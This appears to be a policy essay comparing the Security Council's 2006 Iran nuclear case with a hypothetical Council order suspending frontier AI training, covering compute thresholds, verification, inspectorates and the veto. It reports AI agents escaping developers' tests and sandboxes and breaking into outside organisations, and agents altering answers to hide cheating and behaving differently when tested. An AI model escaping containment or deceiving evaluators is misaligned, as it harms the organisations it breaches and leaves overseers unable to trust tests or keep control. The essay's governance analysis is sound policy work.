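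Altman suggested a test of this kind. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he wanted companies to hold off building a system until they have strong evidence that they can align it (make it act as people intend), monitor it and keep it safe. This test is clearer than anything the Council told Iran in 2006 because it specifies what the developer must show, but it leaves open how strong the evidence must be and who judges it. Bengio told the same meeting that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit, so if both men are right, the companies should not be building their next systems.

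### Weighing the developers' warnings

The Iran case has no equivalent to the developers' statements. Iran's ambassador denied that its programme posed any threat, whereas Altman and Amodei told the Council that their own work might. People are usually more credible when they say something that could cost them money, and both men have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

They may also have had something to gain. Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises its capability. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt. In Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), he answered that the behaviour of the companies' systems is well documented and that independent experts have validated it. This is the right kind of answer because it does not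 depend on anyone's sincerity.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave the Council a different emphasis. An AI agent had attacked his own company that July, yet he warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. He thought the biggest risk was an imbalance of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted open-source tools to be used more widely and companies to share full records of what their agents had done. Hugging Face's business depends on open sharing, so he had an interest too, but his evidence shows that people who took the July attack seriously did not all draw the same conclusion from it.

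The companies' conduct is harder to interpret than their words. Shortly before the meeting, Amodei had called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. A sceptic could conclude that the warnings are insincere. But each company might be willing to slow down only if its rivals did, in which case an outside rule could help all of them. Bengio rejected this excuse and told the Council that the race was "the product of choices" by the companies, which could slow down if they wanted to.

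### The incidents and the outside evidence

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from tests run by leading developers and entered the computers of outside organisations. Barrot wrote that models acting outside their designers' limits are a very real threat, and gave this as France's reason for convening the Council. He added that governments would be naive to think they knew of every case.

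The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their current systems, but weaker evidence that a future system would escape for good. Similarly, the 164 centrifuges at Natanz were far too few for a bomb, but other governments learned something from them about what might follow. Barrot's remark about unknown cases is the closest the AI debate has come to the IAEA's point about undeclared material. Without a reliable way to find unknown cases, neither a clean record nor a list of known incidents is reassuring.

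Some findings come from outside evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the models' safeguards were off and nobody was actively defending the network.

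These findings show that the systems could do serious damage and that outsiders have less time than they thought, but they do not show that developers have lost control. The difference between METR's estimate and Anthropic's report looks a little like a discrepancy found by an inspector. However, Anthropic had no treaty duty to declare its rate of progress, and METR had access because the company allowed it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but a Council member reading the published report could not check it.

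The UN's own source of evidence is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose terms the General Assembly set in August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and it reports once a year to a global dialogue on governing AI. Bengio is one of its co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the panel published an account of the July attack just as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, so it can report more quickly than once a year.

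The panel can give every government the same facts, which is useful when the companies know so much more than most states. It cannot demand documents, enter a data centre or find that a country has broken a rule, and it has no duty to refer a case to the Council. At the Council's first AI meeting in 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres backed calls for a new UN body and mentioned the IAEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, as possible models. The body the General Assembly created is much closer to the climate panel.

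### How the two files compare

| | Iran, 2005–2006 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding undertaking | NPT and safeguards agreement | No treaty limit on training |
| Voluntary promises | Suspension of enrichment, ended by Iran | Companies' safety commitments |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors with treaty rights | Evaluators whom companies admit; a UN panel that reviews evidence |
| Route to the Council | Report by the IAEA Board | Meetings called by Council members |
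| Concealment | 18 years of undeclared nuclear work | No similar finding against a government |
| What the operators said | The programme posed no threat | The technology could endanger humanity |
| Harm so far | None to other states | Break-ins at outside organisations |

The case against frontier AI is stronger than the case against Iran on admitted danger and on harm already done, but much weaker on the fault of any particular state. The IAEA Board attributed its lack of confidence to Iran's own conduct, and a missing assurance alone had not brought other countries before the Council.

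With AI, the assurance is missing for almost every developer. No inspectorate has ever had confidence in the developers, so that confidence is better described as never established than as lost. Supporters of a finding would argue that the incidents and the developers' own warnings can serve the same purpose as concealment did in Iran's case, because they too give grounds for doubt beyond incomplete paperwork. This argument is reasonable for the technology as a whole, but it gives the Council little reason to single out one country or company.

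Bengio told the Council about another kind of concealment, in which agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. Whether or not a machine can intend to deceive, a good test result is weak evidence if the system behaves differently during tests. Inspectors similarly learned little about undeclared plants by visiting declared ones. But a model's evasion of a test mainly shows that its developer's tests do not work, whereas a government that hides a programme has broken faith with other governments.

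The AI case would be closer to Iran's if a government agreed to report large training projects and then hid one, or kept secret a serious incident that affected another country. It would also be closer if a developer promised a specific fix, had the same kind of escape again and refused to let outsiders examine the cause. Each of these failures would give the Council a documented reason to discount later assurances. Some of them can happen only after states have accepted duties to report. Bengio has called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, and Amodei for ways to verify what models can do. These measures would also create the means of detecting a breach.

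### What the Council has done about AI

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, the United States a second on 19 December 2024, and South Korea a third on 24 September 2025. By then, according to Security Council Report, members broadly agreed that AI could do immense good but was also a potential threat to peace and security if misused. They disagreed about whether the Council should do anything about it.

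The September 2026 session, which France convened, was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Much of Guterres's speech concerned the use of AI in war, and Global Issues quoted him saying that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he also asked for common baselines for frontier systems, agreed ways to verify risks, and independent oversight.

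None of these five meetings produced a threat determination. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) listed no resolution among the Council's documents on AI, only meeting records and an October 2024 presidential statement on science, technology and innovation. Members had difficulty agreeing even on that statement. Early drafts linked scientific developments to early warning and conflict prevention, but the drafters removed the link at one member's request. Coverage of the two 2026 meetings reports speeches and proposals but no vote.

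A smaller group went slightly further on 31 December 2025, when Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement that recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and committed them to "remain seized" of what AI means for it. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, noted that the statement takes no direct position on how to govern AI, and saw this ambiguity as a way to keep the subject open without a dispute over jurisdiction. Four members cannot speak for the Council, and a commitment to keep considering a subject falls well short of determining that it is a threat to the peace.

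### Where the permanent members stand

Britain and France want common rules. In 2023 the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told the Council that AI "knows no borders" and urgently needed global governance. In September 2026 Ed Miliband, by then foreign secretary, said that governments could not ignore the developers' warnings "because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 next year. For France, Barrot argued that the speed at which companies develop AI must match people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and asked states to write the rules within the UN. Taken literally, his principle could justify slowing development, but neither government asked the Council to order a halt.

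The United States rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to impose new global governance. He offered to share its benefits with allies and partners. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) noted that President Donald Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

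The United States objects to an international body that could tell American companies what to build, but it seems willing to exchange information with a rival when each side keeps control of its own industry. It called the Council's meeting in 2024, and the Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents around the time of the September session.

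China favours shared governance with the UN at its centre. In 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway horse". In 2026 his successor, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also called for more open-source cooperation and for public oversight of technology companies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This does not amount to support for a halt. Much of what Fu said concerned access to AI, and a freeze at the frontier could leave the current leaders ahead.

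Russia doubts that the Council is the right place to discuss AI. In 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should discuss it at all and said that experts were already doing so on specialised platforms, as Reuters reported in *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Two years later Russia was still concerned that the Council would pre-empt work elsewhere in the UN. Shang and Tan (2026) describe Russia's position at the 2026 session in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. Russia's representative agreed that human control over AI comes first but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself. He added that international dialogue must be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments.

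Russia's objection is partly about procedure, and it deserves a serious answer because AI will affect every country and most have no seat on the Council. But it does not show that the Council lacks the power to act. Liberia, an elected member, took the opposite view in 2026. Its ambassador said any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", and that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence. He also warned against regulating AI too much or too little.

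### An undeveloped branch of the law

Governments have said very little about Article 39 itself. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 report by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists five gaps in the Council's approach to AI. One is that the implications of AI for determining threats to the peace "remain underdeveloped". Others include the Council's lack of regular access to technical expertise and the difficulty of establishing who is responsible for harm involving AI.

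The report attributes much of the problem to the Council's design, arguing that its founders built it for identifiable actors, attributable conduct and threats that its members could recognise. AI-enabled conflict often involves private companies and opaque systems, and attackers can be hard to trace. This diagnosis fits cyberattacks and disinformation better than frontier training, which needs a large data centre and is usually run by a known company. The harder question for Article 39 is how much danger an openly conducted project must pose to count as a threat to the peace, which the report leaves largely unexplored because it concentrates on conflict.

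The Center thinks a new Council body for AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. It recommends using existing tools, such as regular briefings, and clarifying how AI bears on threat determinations. It also suggests that repeated debates can gradually shape customary international law, the unwritten rules formed by what states do and accept as binding. That may be happening with human control over the use of force, which many governments endorse in similar words. It is much less likely to happen soon with limits on AI training, because the United States, where much of the work takes place, rejected them in the same debates.

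## What a Council order to suspend AI training would need

Even if the permanent members agreed that frontier AI threatened the peace, the Council would still need an order that governments could obey and inspectors could check. Its drafters could copy the structure of Resolution 1696, but they would have to define the activity to be suspended, choose which states must suspend it and create an inspectorate. The suspension in Resolution 1696 applied to a single state, and the IAEA had already described the activity and had a working inspectorate.

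### A hypothetical order

Suppose the Council has determined that training highly capable systems is a threat to the peace while their developers cannot demonstrate control over them. An order modelled on resolution 1696, with the dates and exit conditions that the Iran text lacked, might look like this:

| Element | Resolution 1696 | Hypothetical AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Activity suspended | Enrichment-related and reprocessing work | Training runs above a stated amount of computation |
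| States bound | Iran | Every state that hosts frontier developers or large AI data centres |
| Verifier | IAEA | A temporary inspectorate that the Council creates |
| Deadline | Report due after 31 days | Stop at once; declare data centres within 30 days |
| Next step | Intention to adopt sanctions | Ban on supplying AI chips to a state that refuses access |
| Duration | No end date | 180 days, unless the Council renews it |
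| Evidence that lifts it | Not stated | Outside testers confirm that developers have fixed named failures of control |

Article 40 lets the Council call on "the parties concerned", which in 2006 meant Iran. A worldwide halt to AI training would have no obvious parties, because no state is in a formal dispute with another over a training run. The drafters could name the states where training takes place as the parties concerned, or cite Chapter VII without specifying an article.

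The order would also have to leave the parties' rights and position intact, and in AI a government's position includes its lead over rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A 180-day order that bound only the United States would therefore erase its lead. If the order also bound China, most of the lead would survive, although developers further behind could keep working until they reached the limit.

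Companies have already halted work for short periods. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A brief suspension is therefore practical. But like Iran's 2003 suspension, these halts were voluntary, and the companies could end them when they chose.

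### Limiting computation

The simplest way to define the activity to be suspended is by the amount of arithmetic a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The institute is an American group that wants governments to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

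Computation is a convenient measure because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The table gives rough figures for a 90-day training run on Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at half their top speed. The prices are based on the draft's figure of about $500,000 for sixteen chips in 2025.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips needed | Cost of the chips |
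|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | $0.1 million |
| 10²⁴ | 260 | $8 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2,600 | $81 million |
| 10²⁶ | 26,000 | $810 million |

A site with 26,000 chips is hard to hide, but 260 chips would fit in a large room, so the draft also bans groups of more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. On the same assumptions, sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

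A fixed limit on computation weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as large training runs.

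Anthropic's disclosures of 4 December 2026 suggest that this weakness is serious. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that a large part of the recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, not just more computation. McCandlish added that relying on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

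On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computation. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered "most" of its models, so the strongest might have used more computation, and that the important figure is how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. Another commenter inferred that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

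The disclosure weakens a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP more than it weakens the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A Claude model that used 10²⁵ FLOP would still exceed the draft's limit tenfold. However, the figures mean that inspectors must be able to find smaller amounts of hardware to be sure that nobody is secretly training a comparable model.

The length of the order matters more than the exact threshold. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a permitted training run after 180 days would be equivalent to one about 1.7 times as large at the start. Even with tenfold annual improvement, the factor would be only about 3. After five years at the threefold rate, it would be 243. A limit on computation therefore suits a short provisional order much better than a permanent ban, unless the ban also covers research. But if a short order left research alone, developers could save up their improvements and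 use them all when it expired, so the order might delay the next generation of systems by less than 180 days.

The order would also have to cover every stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). If the order covered only new models, a company could keep strengthening its existing ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this with a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training, which applies to all models that exist when the treaty enters into force.

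### Limiting capability

The Council could instead limit what AI systems can do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI favours perplexity as the yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better.

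This is closer than a FLOP count to what worries the Council's briefers. But, as Constantin points out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The Council could in principle appoint a checker and set a penalty, but it would need technical advice to choose the limit sensibly.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but objected that perplexity, which is closely related to pretraining loss, measures none of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese-language report, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit set between the losses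 of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital. The comparisons are rough, since the two companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic did not test every model in the same way. But the differences between GPT-4o and o1, and between GPT-4.5 and o3, look too large to come from testing alone.

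A developer could also worsen a model's perplexity score on purpose without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". They still think a perplexity limit would be useful as part of a larger scheme. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

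Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are better evidence of danger than FLOP or perplexity, but testers can fully measure capability and evasion only once the model exists. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because afterwards governments would have to control their use as well as their training. A Council order should therefore define the forbidden activity by the amount of computation, which a developer knows in advance, and use capability tests to decide whether to continue the halt or change the threshold.

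A different approach would limit how a company divides its chips between purposes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose this division and that an independent auditor verify it. They estimate that capping the share spent on making models more capable at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, by a year. Companies could still serve customers and do safety research. The disadvantage for a Council order is that someone would have to classify each project, which is difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful.

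### Inspectors, dates and an exit

The Council could create an inspectorate, as it did for Iraq, but Iraq had accepted inspections after losing a war. An AI inspectorate would need access to private data centres in countries that had not been defeated and would have less reason to agree.

The companion treaty lists methods such a body might use: cameras, measurements of power and heat, devices on the chips, and repeating a declared task elsewhere to see whether the result matches. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. As in the Council's approach to Iran, the operator would have to remove the doubt, but here there would be a clear test and an immediate consequence. Reinforcement learning would be particularly hard for inspectors to identify, because it involves running a model many times and can look like ordinary use.

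The same draft gives governments 120 days to find their large groups of chips, list them and move them to declared sites. If the Council adopted that timetable, inspectors would have a full register for only the last 60 days of a 180-day order. The Council could make the order last a year, or require the register first and start the halt once it was complete. Waiting for the register would make the halt easier to verify but would give developers four months to rush through large training runs.

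If a state refused access, the hypothetical order would next ban supplying it with AI chips. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a ban would hurt most countries badly. It would affect the United States much less, because US companies design many of those chips, and would have a limited effect on China, which produces its own.

The condition for ending a halt must fit its intended length. Scher and colleagues would lift their halt after alignment research had a track record of several years and experts agreed that its methods worked on superintelligence. The 2026 conference version of their paper also cites a public statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is "strong public buy-in". These conditions might take decades to meet, so they could suit a treaty but not a measure the Council calls provisional. Public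 approval is also as hard to certify as the "international confidence" Iran had to regain.

A provisional order needs narrower conditions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, contributed to some recent incidents. The Council could ask each developer to identify such faults, repair them and let outside testers try to reproduce the failures. These conditions would give developers a finite task, comparable to Libya's surrender of two named suspects. Passing the tests would not prove that the next model was controllable, especially if models behave differently when tested.

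### The veto

The main obstacle is the veto, which Article 27(3) gives the permanent members. The same provision requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only "in decisions under Chapter VI, and under paragraph 3 of Article 52". Article 52(3) requires the Council to encourage the settlement of local disputes through regional bodies. Article 40 is in Chapter VII, so a permanent member could veto an order under it even if that member were a party to the dispute.

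The United States and China, where most frontier AI work takes place, could therefore each vote on an order to halt their own companies, and either could veto it even if the other fourteen members voted in favour. If both abstained, the other thirteen members could adopt the order with nine votes, provided that Britain, France and Russia did not vote against it. The order would then bind the United States and China under Article 25, so each would probably abstain only if it was prepared to accept that result.

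Moving the text to Chapter VI would not solve the problem. The United States and China would have to abstain only if the Council treated the matter as a dispute to which they were parties, and permanent members have seldom accepted a duty to abstain. Even if both abstained, the Council could only recommend a halt, and Russia could still veto the recommendation. Procedural decisions, such as holding a meeting or inviting a speaker, need nine votes, and no permanent member can veto them. The Council can therefore keep discussing AI even while it is unable to adopt a binding order.

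### An order for everyone else

The Council is more likely to adopt an order that mainly restricts other countries. It could do this without naming them, either by exempting states with "adequate national oversight", a test that the United States and China would make sure they passed, or by setting the limit just above the models those two countries had already built. The order would formally bind every state but mainly restrict those that were behind in AI.

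Those states would object that the governments telling them to stop were the ones whose companies had created the danger. Iran's ambassador made a similar complaint in 2006 about the nuclear powers that sponsored resolution 1696. Defenders of unequal rules can reply that the NPT also treats states unequally but has probably kept down the number of nuclear powers. In return, non-nuclear states also received access to peaceful technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

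The reply is reasonable if the danger is misuse, since each additional country that trained a system that could help someone make a biological weapon would add to the risk. But it fails if the danger is loss of control, because the most capable systems are the most likely to escape control, and those belong to the leaders in AI development. An order that stopped training in Brazil but allowed it in California would do very little to address the warnings the Council heard in September.

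Restrictions on other countries would still matter if the United States and China had already suspended AI training. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by those two alone would fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up. A Council order would therefore be more useful and fairer if it extended to every country limits that the United States and China had already accepted.

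### Four alternatives

| Option | Speed | Consent needed | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| General resolution like 1540 | Months | Nine Council votes and no veto | National reports |
| Standing resolution | Slow to agree, quick to apply | The same, but before a crisis | Findings by an existing inspectorate |
| Treaty with its own agency | Probably years | Each state that joins | Chip registers and inspections |
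| US-China agreement, then Council endorsement | Depends on two governments | Both governments, then the Council | Whatever they agree, plus their own intelligence |

A general resolution could require every state to license large training runs, protect models from theft and report serious incidents. Each government would regulate its own companies, so the United States would have less reason to veto it. The Council has legislated this way before, in Resolution 1540, but the committee that oversees that resolution examines what governments report and has no inspectors. An AI resolution overseen the same way would not stop a government that reported falsely.

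Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that the Council adopt a standing resolution setting out in advance what would happen to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. The state would have to give inspectors wider access for a time and, if it still did not cooperate, suspend its most sensitive nuclear work. The aim was to settle the rules before Council members knew which friend or rival the rules would affect. The Council never adopted the proposal. Instead, in resolution 1887 (2009), it kept its discretion to determine whether a given case of non-compliance was a threat.

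An AI version of Goldschmidt's proposal could require a state that hid a large training run to open its data centres and suspend further runs. If the duty followed automatically from the inspectors' finding, no one could veto it at that stage. But the original proposal required little of the permanent members, which the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Two of them know that they would be the most likely targets of an AI version. They would also have to trust an inspectorate that does not yet exist.

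The companion treaty provides the fullest verification. The Security Council's five permanent members would have seats on its agency's fifteen-member Executive Council, but most decisions, including approval of a surprise inspection, would need only a majority. The host government would have to grant access within 24 hours. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The treaty also avoids arguments about intent by presuming that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence.

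The draft treaty's enforcement clauses are much harder to defend. They would let members sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, even in states that never joined, and call this self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. But Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Nor can a treaty take away the Charter rights of states outside it. The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps to try first. To use force lawfully against an outsider that has attacked no one, members would need the Council's authorisation, and would again face the veto.

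A treaty also depends on consent, and a member could withdraw with a year's notice, although it would first have to give up its large groups of chips. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 relies more directly on national power. Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, and it supports each country's own efforts to verify that the other complies.

An agreement between those two governments could come sooner than a treaty, since fewer governments would have to sign. The Council could then endorse it and make its limits binding on others, much as it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015. Such an agreement is a long way off. Borenstein and Peltz reported in September that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. That mechanism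 would not limit anyone's training. But an agreement that did would remove the main risk of a veto, because the two governments most likely to use one would already have agreed. It would also apply first to the countries where the danger is greatest.

### What would have to exist first

The Council could act against Iran because Iran had agreed to duties, inspectors could check whether it met them, and the IAEA had to report what it found. Governments would need to set up the same kinds of duties, inspections and mandatory reporting for AI, and they could start before anyone agreed to a halt.

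States might agree to modest duties, such as declaring training runs above a certain size, keeping a register of large data centres and reporting incidents in which a system escaped its developer's control. The companion treaty requires advance notice of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, along with the training code. Concealing a run would breach such duties even if training itself were not limited, just as concealment was a breach in Iran's case.

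The inspectors would need access rights that a lab could not withdraw. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. This is more access than the IAEA had at many Iranian sites, but Anthropic could withdraw it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, but not to publish that evidence. An international inspectorate could also protect trade secrets, as the IAEA does, but it would have to be able to show the full evidence to the officials judging it.

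The inspectorate would also need a duty to tell the Council about any serious breach it found or serious question it could not resolve. The regular briefings that the Center on International Cooperation recommends would help, but the IAEA's Statute goes further by requiring a report even when some members do not want one. An AI agreement could copy that rule and add a deadline, so that a majority of the agency's members could not hold back a finding for months, as the IAEA Board did in 2005 and 2025.
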